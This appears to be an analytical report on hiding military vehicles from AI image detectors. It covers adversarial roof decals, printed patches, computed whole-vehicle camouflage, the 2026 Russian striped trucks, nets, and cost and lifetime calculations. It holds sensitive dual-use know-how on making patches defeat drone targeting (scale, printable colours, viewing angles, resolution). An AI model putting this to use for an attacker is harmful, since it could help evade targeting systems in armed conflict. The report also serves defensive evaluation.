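Shared architecture and training data should make the two models' gradients more similar. The strong transfer from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2 fits this explanation, and a result from Bayer and colleagues weakly supports it. They tested patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, all pretrained on the same public collection. They had computed some of these patches against detectors hardened by repeated training on earlier patches. In one version of the procedure, patches from more heavily hardened detectors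 tended to work less well on the ordinary ones, possibly because the two kinds of detector had become less alike internally, but another version showed the opposite trend.

Shared starting weights ought to help as well, but none of these tests isolates their effect from that of shared data and design.

In *AdvSerial*, D-DETR's patches fooled YOLO much more often than YOLO's patches fooled D-DETR. The angle between the two models' gradients can't explain this difference alone, because it is the same whichever model is the target. *AdvSerial* attributes the difference to detection heads (the final layers that produce the boxes) and training objectives, but the YOLO models may also be more sensitive.

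Shrestha and colleagues' tests of roof decals show how much the target model's own weakness can matter. They computed each decal using two models at once, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, then tried it on others. The table gives net attack success, the decal's success rate minus that of an ordinary decal of the same size. The ranges cover two sets of printing colours.

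| Target | Attacker's access | Net attack success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | White box | 10.0–12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | None, but same family | 1.3–1.7 |
| DeepLabv3 | None, different family | 49.4–59.6 |
| RetinaNet | White box | 1.7–1.9 |
| YOLOv8n | None | 0.5–2.6 |

Full knowledge of RetinaNet barely helped the attack, while a model that wasn't used in the optimisation failed about half the time, so a defender can't count on an unusual architecture for protection. Nor can an attacker count on a related substitute model. Similarity to SegFormer-B0 didn't help against SegFormer-B2, even though Shrestha and colleagues had trained both further on the same simulated pictures.

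### Are the knowledge requirements really high?

Zhang and colleagues' image and drone experiments don't support their claim that hiding objects is difficult in practice partly because the attacker must know a lot about the target model. In the image experiment, they consider 18 percent accuracy bad enough to disrupt operations, and they say in a note that disclosing details of the model gave the attacker only minor advantages. In the drone trial, the attacker had complete knowledge of the models and the printed patches still had limited success. The study's clearest example of an impractical knowledge requirement comes from audio, where the sophisticated attack needed full access to a speech model.

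The conclusion is easier to defend if "knowledge" means whatever it takes to build a good substitute. Building one was easy with CIFAR-10, but an attacker facing a military detector has to guess the sensor, the height, the terrain and the family of model, then collect and label suitable pictures. Zhang and colleagues warn that building an effective substitute could be hard. YOLO patches had a 4 to 30 percent success rate on Faster R-CNN, which suggests how much a bad guess can weaken an attack.

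An attacker probably doesn't need the model's weights, but needs a reasonable idea of what kind of model the target uses and what its input images look like. Analysts can often learn this without stealing anything, which makes the knowledge considerably easier to get.

### What secrecy is worth

Let s₁ be the share of vehicles a pattern hides when its designer has better access to the model, and s₀ the share without it. If N vehicles worth V each come under the detector once during the pattern's lifetime, and every vehicle it finds is lost, the access is worth at most

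N × V × (s₁ − s₀)

Suppose ten trucks are worth $100,000 each, an invented figure. If access to the model's details raises the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points, the gap between RAND's black-box and white-box attacks, that access is worth up to $100,000. If it raises the rate by 60 points, it is worth up to $600,000. In each case, the defender should pay no more than that amount to keep the details secret from this particular opponent.

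Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first, while weighing the cost of doing so. They also tested a defence for when an opponent steals the weights. The defender splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. After a theft, the defender switches to a reserve model, which the thief can attack only as a black box.

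But each model learns from less data. Under the black-box attack, three models each trained on a third of the pictures were 10 to 12 percent accurate, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all of them. Shelving therefore lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points if nobody steals the weights. If somebody does, it raises accuracy by 2 to 4 points, because the white-box attack left the single model 8 percent accurate. On these numbers, shelving is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 60 to 80 percent, even assuming that the defender notices the theft at once.

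Another defence shuffled the pixels of every picture in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew, but it cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent.

Ordinary retraining replaces the weights without splitting the data. New weights alone may not help much, since RAND's attacker who had the data and architecture but not the weights still reduced accuracy to 10 percent. Retraining is a much stronger defence when the new training pictures include the pattern.

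## What survives printing, distance and viewing angle

Even an attacker with full knowledge of the target model controls only the file sent to the printer. Ink, sunlight, distance and the camera all degrade the pattern before it reaches the detector. Most of the success rates so far come from patterns that researchers pasted into pictures digitally, which avoids nearly all of these losses.

### Printed colours

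A screen can display colours that ink can't reproduce. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference by printing a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they planned to use, then scanning it. The median printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 units, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. The printed colours were also 46 percent less vivid on average.

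A designer can avoid much of this loss by letting the optimiser use only colours from the scanned chart. Shrestha and colleagues tested this restriction in simulation by comparing decals computed from the chart's colours with decals computed from evenly spaced screen colours, with three runs of each. The restriction was not a consistent handicap, since the printable colours made the decal 12 percentage points more successful against DeepLabv3, a segmentation model, and 1.8 points less successful against the detector YOLOv8n.

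The particular hues a printer can produce may matter more than their number. The team tried three random palettes that roughly matched the printable one in number of colours, lightness and vividness but had different hues. Success ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 percent, and they couldn't explain why. An army whose workshops use different printers might get patches of quite different strength, though checking each printer with a colour chart and a scanner is cheap.

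### Space on the vehicle

A roof patch has to fit on one flat panel. Software can paste a large square across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could stick a real decal across all three. Shrestha and colleagues therefore kept their main decal to 2 metres square on a single upper surface. Du and colleagues printed a roof patch measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres, the size of an A0 poster.

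A decal on a large roof can help the defender. The 2-metre decal covered about 18 percent of a simulated box truck's roof. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 normally missed much of the truck's plain body, and anything on the roof gave it more to recognise. A grey square improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 percent of views. The computed decal also improved the outline on average, but by less than an ordinary printed decal did.

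The attacker can also put the pattern on the ground. Du and colleagues laid three strips around a parked car, each 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres. In digital tests on a street scene, the strips cut the detector's objectness score by 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for the roof patch. The roof patch worked better when both were printed. With the cars in the sun, it cut the score by 75 percent for a grey car and 72 percent for a white one, while the strips cut it by 57 and 25 percent.

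Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and viewpoint weaken the strips more than they weaken a roof patch, because the patch keeps its position on the car. The strips also use almost twice as much material and stay behind when the car drives away.

### Glare, dust and weather

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep from a drone as it drove around a desert property in California. Glare from the bodywork, dust from the wheels and trees that hid parts of the vehicle altered the patch's colours in the video. These conditions weakened the patch, but they also made the Jeep harder for the detector to identify.

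In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light reduced the effect of a computed roof patch on objectness from 73 to 64 percent. But they also reduced the detector's average precision on cars without a patch from 56 to 34 percent.

Ordinary differences in sunlight seem to matter less. Du and colleagues' roof patch cut the grey car's score by about 75 percent in both sun and shade, and the white car's by 72 percent in sun and 80 percent in shade. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 10.8 percent in the evening to 17.4 percent in the morning.

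There is much less evidence on wear. Du and colleagues printed on coated paper, and their videos of patched cars total just under four minutes. An army can't tell from this whether a vinyl patch still works after a month of mud, rain and sun, or how often a crew would have to wash it.

### Viewing angle

Suppose a drone flies at a fixed height and looks at a roof patch at an angle θ from the vertical. The line of sight is longer than the height by a factor of 1/cos θ, so both sides of the patch shrink in the picture by cos θ. The patch also tilts away from the camera, which shortens it by another cos θ in one direction. The number of pixels on the patch is then

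pixels at angle θ = pixels from directly above × cos³ θ

At 35 degrees from vertical, the patch keeps 55 percent of its pixels. At 60 degrees, it keeps an eighth.

Shrestha and colleagues' decal lost its effect faster than this. It succeeded in 28.9 percent of simulated views within 10 degrees of vertical, 7.4 percent between 30 and 40 degrees, and none of the 80 views beyond 60 degrees. The team designed it only for views within 8 degrees of vertical. A decal designed for slanting views might work better from those angles, but it would have to work across a wider range of pictures and would probably do worse from directly above.

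No roof design helps much against a drone that comes in low from the side, because its camera sees mainly doors and wheels.

### Pixels on the patch

The last loss is resolution. If a patch is s metres wide and the ground sample distance is g metres per pixel, the patch spans s/g pixels. For a camera pointing straight down from height h, g is h divided by the focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera has a focal length of about 711 pixels, so from a height of 40 metres each pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground.

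A 2-metre patch is then about 36 pixels wide and covers nearly 1,300 pixels in total. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the resolution of the satellite images in the public xView dataset, it is about 7 pixels wide and covers about 44.

Resolution limits the detail that reaches the detector. A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes, or it blends them into one tone. The finest stripes that can survive therefore repeat every 11 centimetres at the drone's resolution and every 60 centimetres at the satellite's. Only about three pairs of stripes would fit across the 2-metre patch in the satellite picture.

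A designer can adapt by using larger shapes, up to a point. In Woo and Lee's digital tests of strips around a car, patterns computed without a penalty for fine detail cut objectness by 33 percent. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81 percent, but a very strong one lowered it to 47 percent because the pattern became almost uniform.

The table shows how Shrestha and colleagues' decal performed against SegFormer-B0 at different heights, with the camera looking almost straight down. The pixel counts are calculated for the middle of each height band.

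| Height | Pixels across the 2 m decal | Views in which the model lost the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | About 58 | 69.1% (47 of 68) |
| 30–40 m | About 41 | 18.2% (10 of 55) |
| 40–50 m | About 32 | 6.7% (4 of 60) |
| 50–63 m | About 25 | 3.6% (2 of 55) |

These are raw success rates, but an ordinary decal of the same size scored close to zero at every height, so nearly all of the decline reflects the computed pattern becoming less effective. The tests used one model and three simulated vehicles, so the exact percentages could easily change with different vehicles.

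The attacker could use a larger patch, but the material needed grows with the square of the distance. To span 36 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, a patch would have to be 10.7 metres on each side. That is 29 times the area of the 2-metre patch and longer than an 8-metre truck. Against a satellite, the size of the roof therefore limits the attacker before the cost of vinyl does.

A sharper camera helps the detector by putting more pixels on the truck, but it may not be enough to defeat the patch, because it captures the patch in more detail too.

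### How much the pattern adds

A detector may miss a few more vehicles when there is any object on the roof. To measure this effect, Shrestha and colleagues tested the adversarial decal and an ordinary printed decal of the same size on 2,534 simulated views. Net success is the miss rate with the adversarial decal minus the miss rate with the ordinary one, counting only vehicles that the model had located without a decal. The figures below are for the adversarial decal in printable colours, and some differences look 0.1 off because of rounding.

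| Model | Task | Computed decal | Ordinary decal | Net success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detection | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

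The decal in screen colours did slightly better against detectors. Its net success of 2.6 percentage points on YOLOv8n was the highest on any detector, and means that the computed pattern hides a vehicle in about one more view out of every 38 than an ordinary decal does. Without subtracting the ordinary decal's result, the success rate would be 6.3 percent.

Even the few successes against detectors look fragile. In the examples that Shrestha and colleagues show, the vehicle's score fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, just under the detection threshold of 0.50. A defender who lowered the threshold to 0.40 would detect these vehicles again, but would also get more false detections.

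The 59.6 points on DeepLabv3 show that a printable decal can defeat some models. But an attacker can't choose the defender's model, and this one was unusually weak. An ordinary decal made it miss about one vehicle in six, and Shrestha and colleagues call its detection rate on clean pictures anomalous.

Controls can also change how strong a result looks. In digital tests, Woo and Lee's computed roof patch reduced average precision from 56.2 to 6.0 percent, but a random patch of the same size reduced it to 20.0 percent, which is 72 percent of the computed patch's drop. Measured by objectness, the random patch had only 40 percent of the computed patch's effect, so how much the pattern adds depends on the metric as well as the control.

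### Trials with printed patches

Three teams printed patterns for vehicles and photographed them from above, or from a scaled-down equivalent.

| Trial | Printed pattern | Height | Target model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | A0 paper patch on a car roof, or strips around the car | 40 m and 60 m | YOLOv3, fully known | Average objectness 25–80% lower |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Paper patch, 1.22 m square, on a Jeep roof; others on the ground | Mostly 122 m | Four versions of Faster R-CNN, known to varying degrees | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
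| Shrestha and colleagues | Scaled-down 2 m decal on die-cast models | Equivalent of 21–49 m | RetinaNet, fully known | No success in 21 pairs of photographs |

Du and colleagues concluded that physical patches are a realistic threat, and theirs is the only one of the three trials to support that. They filmed patched cars in a street and a car park. In the street, the roof patches cut average objectness by 66 to 80 percent. In the car park, it fell by 79 percent for a blue car, 49 percent for a grey one and 25 percent for a white one.

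Lowering a car's detection score doesn't always hide it. Suppose a car scores 0.92 without a patch and the detector's reporting threshold is 0.50. If a patch cuts the score by 25 percent, to 0.69, the detector still reports the car. A 49 percent cut lowers the score to 0.47, so the detector misses it.

The physical trial also compared patched cars only with bare cars. In digital tests for the same car park, a patch of random colours cut objectness by 51 percent, more than the printed computed patch did on the grey or white car. The two kinds of test aren't strictly comparable, but without a printed random patch nobody can tell how much of the physical effect came from the pattern. The street results are better evidence that the pattern mattered, because random roof patches there cut objectness by only 29 percent in digital tests.

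Hartnett and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after recording 22 videos. Their patches had no apparent effect on the detector's output, and they describe the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". They caution that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that they didn't explore the possible settings systematically.

The RAND drone trial by Zhang and colleagues had similarly limited results, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation. All five members of Hartnett's team also worked on the RAND report, and both publications involve a Jeep and a camera drone, so they probably draw on the same filming.

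Woo and Lee do not add a second positive trial either. Their physical scores and their totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whose paper they cite in the caption of their results table. Only their digital results can be independent, although Shrestha and colleagues cite the study as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results.

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, appears to extend the evidence to much longer ranges, but its attack was purely digital. The researchers used real videos of military and civilian vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They computed a faint pattern and laid it over the entire video frame, which an opponent could do only with access to the camera or its output.

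On daytime thermal video, the overlay reduced average precision from 0.55 to 0.07, while random noise of the same strength had no effect. Distance barely weakened the overlay because it covers every pixel of the frame, however small the vehicle looks. A printed roof patch shrinks in the image along with the vehicle, so the result doesn't show how far away such a patch would work.

van Lier and colleagues did find a limit that matters to anyone who plans to face several kinds of camera. The overlay they had computed for daytime thermal video cut average precision by 97 percent on that sensor and by only 29 percent on visible-light video. In the other direction, the cut was 7 percent.

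### Why the trials disagree

Du and colleagues designed their patches to minimise the objectness score of the car under the patch, whereas Hartnett and colleagues used a method that increases the detector's overall error. Hartnett's patches mostly produce many false boxes inside the patch, sometimes while suppressing detections elsewhere. The team acknowledges that such a patch makes no practical sense on the vehicle it is meant to hide, and that they mounted it on the Jeep for convenience.

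In their digital tests on a version of Faster R-CNN trained on drone pictures, the larger computed patch cut average precision from 71 to 2 percent, but average recall only from 77 to 73 percent. The patch therefore concealed few vehicles. The detector still found most of them, but it also produced many false detections. On another version, trained on pictures from aircraft, the patch cut recall from 62 to 1 percent.

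Hartnett and colleagues attribute the failure to scale. A patch 160 pixels wide in xView's satellite pictures represents a square 48 metres on each side, but they printed it at 1.22 metres, about 40 times smaller. In one digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. They computed all but one of their patches without random changes of size, angle or brightness, whereas Du and colleagues varied all three and roughly matched the patch's digital size to its printed size.

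The detector reported false objects inside the printed patches when Hartnett and colleagues photographed them close up with a phone, but not when they photographed the Jeep with several patches attached. Printing was therefore probably not the reason the patches failed on the Jeep.

Du and colleagues also had an advantage in distance. If both teams had used a camera with the field of view of Shrestha's simulated one, recording 1,920 pixels across, Du's A0 patch at 60 metres would have spanned about 21 pixels along its longer side, and Hartnett's desert patch at 122 metres about 11. Du and colleagues also tested each patch in the place they had designed it for, while Hartnett and colleagues computed theirs on existing image collections that differed noticeably from the test site, although one collection showed a vehicle in the California desert.

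Each trial therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The desert trial doesn't show that a correctly scaled patch designed to hide a vehicle would fail at 122 metres. The street trial shows that a patch can lower a known detector's scores in a place the designer has already photographed, so the method suits a parked aircraft better than a moving truck.

Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal for concealment, at a realistic scale and in printable colours, so they could have learned more from their physical test. They photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without scaled-down decals. Shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor leaves the number of pixels the vehicle occupies unchanged, but it doesn't reproduce haze, aircraft motion or the finish of a full-size vehicle.

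None of the 21 pairs in the simulated height range succeeded, so the true success rate is at most 13.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound doesn't rule out the 12.1 percent the team expected from simulation. It also treats the pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the bound to about 35 percent.

The decal's low success rate in simulation could explain the result without any failure to transfer from screen to print. Its simulated success rate against RetinaNet was only 5.1 percent across all views, and at that rate 21 attempts would all fail about one time in three. The session's only success came at closer range and below the simulated heights, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues left it out of the bound because of its height. One success in two usable photographs is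 not enough to calculate a rate, but it fits the simulated pattern of decals working best at short range.

### What printing and fitting cost

Du and colleagues give the size and weight of the paper they used but not its price, so the prices here are assumptions chosen to show how the costs scale: $30 a square metre for printed outdoor vinyl and $50 an hour for a fitter. A vehicle 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high has an outer surface of about 35 square metres if treated as a box without its underside.

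| | A0 roof patch (1 m²) | 2 m square roof patch (4 m²) | Full wrap (35 m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed vinyl | $30 | $120 | $1,050 |
| Fitting | $50 (1 hour) | $50 (1 hour) | $1,000 (20 hours) |
| Total | $80 | $170 | $2,050 |

If vinyl cost twice as much, the totals would be $110, $290 and $3,100. A wrap would still cost more than ten times as much as the larger roof patch, and the vehicle would be out of service for two or three working days. But unlike a roof patch, a wrap would cover the sides. The trials above tested patches, so they don't show how well a printed wrap works at a distance or when dirty.

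For a small fleet, designing the roof patch costs much more than making it. The two weeks of an engineer's time assumed earlier would cost $8,000, or $800 per vehicle for a fleet of ten, compared with $80 to $170 to print and fit each patch.

The attacker also has to pay for a test flight. Hartnett and colleagues' patches worked on screen but failed outdoors, which the team discovered only by hiring a drone photographer to film them. Du and colleagues cite the cost of physical experiments, including aviation approval and staff, as one reason they didn't test every combination of conditions. An army with its own drones and training grounds would spend mostly crew time, but it would need a separate flight for each height, angle and type of camera it expected to face.

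## Paint, nets and improvised changes to a vehicle's appearance

A crew needs no printer, optimiser or copy of the enemy's detector to paint its truck or cover it with a net. The crew can't calculate what the detector will do, so it relies on general weaknesses. A detector has difficulty finding a truck that looks like its surroundings, and it may also fail to recognise one that looks unlike the trucks in its training pictures.

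### Blending in and looking unfamiliar

Camouflage that blends a vehicle into its background hides much the same clues from people and models. Green paint softens a truck's edges against trees, and a net also covers its wheels and windows. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* summarises work by van der Burg and colleagues (2025), who found that detectors such as YOLO could stand in for human observers when judging camouflage, although the two diverged at close range.

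An unfamiliar appearance makes the information in a picture harder for the model to use, but doesn't remove it. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that an algorithm learns to connect colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. For Russian vehicles, forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious clues. Stripes that cover both could lower a truck's score below the detector's threshold.

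Black and white stripes can make a truck harder for software to recognise, but they attract people's attention in a green field. Anyone who has seen a few trucks will still recognise the cab, cargo bed and six wheels in almost any colour.

### The striped trucks of 2026

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with unusual paint began to appear on social media. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns. One has broad zebra stripes and another has leaf-like swirls, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage to Counter AI Drones*. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that the paint on some trucks extends over the wheels and tyres.

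Russia had good reason to try to protect its supply trucks, because Ukraine was attacking them up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Mid-range strikes had increased fourfold between February and May. Some of the attacks on trucks used the American-made Hornet drone. RFE/RL gives its reported price as $6,000, while the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, relaying The Telegraph in *Тактика от 100 години*, puts it at about $4,600.

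The paint's purpose is inferred from its appearance and timing. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier learned from. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, makes the same argument and adds that models often depend on very specific features, which makes them brittle. Neither Humphreys nor De Cubber reported a test on a Ukrainian detector.

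Some Ukrainian experts think the idea makes practically no sense. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports their argument that First World War dazzle paint was meant to mislead optical rangefinders and worked only on large ships at long distances, while machine vision works on different principles. They are right that the naval precedent proves little, but Humphreys's explanation doesn't depend on it, because a strange paint scheme could confuse a classifier without misleading anyone about a truck's speed or course.

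The stripes' effect depends on what the software does during an attack. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which AI may have flagged, and then dives at it without further steering. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, an operator watching several drones may never look at it. If the operator spots the truck anyway, the stripes will probably help only if they also disrupt the final approach. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Most combat drones still have a remote operator whom such paint is unlikely to fool, according to The Economist, as reported in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express pointed out that an operator using a thermal camera may not notice the stripes.

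A simple calculation shows how the two effects could cancel out. Let a be the share of attacks in which the truck's fate depends on automatic recognition, and d the share of losses that stripes prevent in those attacks. If both kinds of attack are otherwise equally dangerous, stripes help only if they increase losses to human-guided attacks by less than

a × d / (1 − a)

If software determines the outcome of 20 percent of attacks and stripes halve the losses in those attacks, a 12.5 percent increase in losses in the other attacks cancels the benefit.

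Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published a success rate for the stripes. Photographs of wrecks can't supply one without a count of the striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Even with that count, the evidence would build up slowly. Tochnyi, a group that analyses public footage, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Suppose one truck in ten had stripes. If the stripes did nothing, about 13 of the 130 strikes would hit striped trucks, and if they halved the risk, about seven would. But even if the stripes did nothing, chance would produce seven or fewer in about one month in twenty. Crews might also put stripes on the trucks that take the most dangerous routes, which would skew the comparison.

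### Tyres on aircraft wings

Images from 2023 showed that Russia had already tried a cheaper alteration, putting car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a "classic unclassified example" of concealment from AI. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

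Her remark is better evidence than an outside expert's guess, because an official in her position could have seen real test results. But RFE/RL doesn't report the models, the kind of imagery or the size of the drop. "Difficulty" could mean lower scores rather than missed aircraft.

The tyres may also have been meant to disrupt missiles and drones that match what their camera sees against a stored image. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* reports that observers in 2023 thought this was Russia's aim. Such a system compares two pictures and doesn't need training to recognise aeroplanes. Tyres could upset the match by changing the outline and texture of the wing. An attacker could then restore the match with a newer reference picture, which might take one reconnaissance flight, whereas a classifier would need many pictures of aircraft with tyres on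 them.

Laying tyres on a parked bomber is practical because the aircraft is worth many millions of dollars, it stays in one place, and the ground crew can clear the wings before take-off. None of this is true of a supply truck, which may be why its crew uses paint.

### How long a paint scheme lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have a short life. The defender would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the painters could change the scheme and start the cycle again. The length of each cycle is the pattern lifetime, and can be written roughly as

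lifetime = time to notice + M / (r × p × k) + time to retrain and update

M is the number of pictures the defender needs, r is the number of trucks its drones film each day, p is the share of those trucks with the pattern, and k is the number of usable pictures from each sighting.

Suppose the defender needs 3,000 pictures, films 200 trucks a day and gets 20 usable pictures of each. Collection takes 15 days if 5 percent of the trucks have stripes, and a day and a half if half of them do. With two weeks for everything else, the paint's useful life falls from 29 days to about 16. An army that paints its whole fleet therefore shortens the paint's useful life, because the defender can collect pictures faster. In practice, collection could take longer, because 20 frames of the same truck improve a model less than pictures of 20 different trucks.

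The defender may not have to wait for real sightings. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* describes software that changes the surface of a vehicle in an existing photograph in seven to eight seconds. The software is meant for attacking detectors, but a defender could use something similar to add stripes to trucks in photographs it has already labelled. At that speed, 3,000 pictures would take six or seven hours. A model trained on them might not recognise a real striped truck, so the defender would still want some real footage to test it.

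Repainting a large fleet costs much more than retraining a model to recognise it. If paint and labour cost $200 per truck, a new scheme for a thousand trucks costs $200,000. If labelling costs $1 per picture and an engineer spends a week on retraining at $100 an hour, the defender spends about $7,000 in response. On these assumptions, retraining is cheaper than repainting for any fleet of more than 35 trucks.

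Paint can still be worth buying for the attacker. A $200 paint job on a $100,000 truck pays for itself if it saves one truck in 500 before the recognition model changes. At that price, an army could reasonably try stripes on an expert's hunch alone. It could also paint every truck differently at little extra cost, because an improvised scheme has no design fee. Varying the patterns would make any single one harder for the defender to learn, though a model trained on enough of them might start to rely on the truck's shape instead of its paint.

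Retraining can also cause false alarms. Marijan, an analyst quoted by Modern Ghana, warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber gave a related reason for keeping military models narrow, saying that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses. However, an unusual paint job may be more likely to confuse a narrower model.

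There is little public evidence that this cycle has taken place. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling scheme might show the patterns evolving, but The War Zone had reported the stripes and the swirls together on 1 June, so the Russians may have been trying both at once. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. By early July, The Economist reported, a Brave1 spokesman was saying that Ukraine adapts faster. That may well be true, but Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so, and it gave neither a date for a retrained model nor recall figures from before and after retraining.

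### Nets and multispectral covers

This cycle of repainting and retraining mostly doesn't apply to nets. An ordinary net works in visible light, while a multispectral cover is also made to reduce a vehicle's thermal and radar signatures. Such a cover can help where paint like the Russian stripes can't, because paint leaves the engine's heat largely unchanged.

Most of the running cost is probably labour. If a cover costs $3,000 and lasts for 300 days of use, and two soldiers paid $15 an hour each need 20 minutes to put it on and 20 minutes to take it off once a day, the material costs $10 a day and the labour $20. These figures are assumptions, not suppliers' prices. Doubling the price of the cover raises the total from $30 to $40 a day. At the original price, stopping and hiding three times a day instead of once raises it to $70. A heavier cover also adds labour because it needs more people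 or more time, and it takes up load that the truck could use for supplies.

The crew also can't use the truck while it is under an ordinary net. A net that hides a truck for 20 hours a day does nothing during the four hours it is on the road, when Ukraine's drones have been hunting supply vehicles. Covers that stay on a moving vehicle avoid this problem, but they can't drape loosely over its outline or join it to the trees beside it.

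The effect on automatic detectors is much harder to estimate, because neither den Hollander's team nor RAND's tested a net, and Ukraine gave no test results with its claim that Avengers detects camouflaged vehicles. An army could measure the effect fairly cheaply by filming the same truck with and without a net, in the same place and from the same heights, and comparing the detector's recall. The test would need several backgrounds, because a green net on a sandy car park may be easier to detect than the bare truck.

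*Structured Adversarial Camouflage*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a hint of how much the effect of ordinary camouflage can vary. The researchers covered the clothes of computer-generated people with random angular patches in five colour schemes, none of them optimised against anything. The detector's average precision (AP, on a scale of 0 to 100) ranged from 59 for coastal colours to 70 for night colours, an 11-point difference associated with colour alone. The comparison includes no plain clothing, so it doesn't show how much the camouflage helped in total.

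### Computed camouflage over a whole surface

A computed pattern can also cover an entire vehicle or set of clothes, which makes the pattern visible from the sides as well as from above. A full wrap costs far more than the roof patches priced earlier.

The design is harder too, because different views can require opposite changes to the same panel. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) rank the views, starting with the one where the attack performs worst, and remove from each later view's correction whatever repeats or opposes the earlier ones. They also found that a distant view samples only scattered points of the surface, so they copy each point's correction to its neighbours to keep the pattern continuous.

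The evidence for whole-surface patterns is mostly digital.

| Work | Surface | Digital result | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Whole car | AP of YOLOv3 fell from 52.5 to 2.3 | Stickers on a 1:24 model car; AP fell from 91.3 to 28.4 |
| *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* | Whole vehicle, from above | AP of Faster R-CNN fell from 98.3 to 18.3 | Patterns projected onto 3D-printed models; confidence fell |
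| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* | Clothing | AP of YOLOv10 fell from 70 to 26, compared with an unoptimised pattern | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Clothing | Faster R-CNN missed 93% of people | Printed shirt and trousers, filmed by a drone |

The AP figures aren't comparable between rows, because the teams used different pictures and the Fraunhofer team applied a stricter measure.

Lou, Liang and colleagues ran the most informative physical test in *R-PGA* (2026). They printed patterns as stickers, put them on a model Audi Q5 and photographed each pattern about 1,200 times, from all sides and in three levels of light. Their pattern did best. They had optimized it for the angles, distances and lighting where the attack was weakest, rather than for average performance. Without this step, YOLOv3 detected the car better in digital tests, with its average precision (AP) rising from 2.3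 to 6.5.

The same trial included five rival patterns, whose results varied widely. ACTIVE reduced AP to 32.8, while DTA reduced it only to 83.3. Lou and colleagues name a third pattern, at 34.5, as the best competitor, which makes their lead look like 6.1 points when it was 4.4. Lighting also made a large difference. The pattern by Liang and colleagues left the detector with an AP of 23 in normal light and 82 in low light, although it had outperformed earlier patterns in simulation.

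DTA's weak result is also relevant to the zebra stripes. The DTA pattern was optimised to fool a detector and covered the whole car, yet YOLOv3 still found the car most of the time, so a strange surface is evidently not enough to defeat every model. However, YOLOv3 was trained on everyday photographs, which show cars in many colours. A military detector trained mainly on green trucks might be worse at detecting striped ones.

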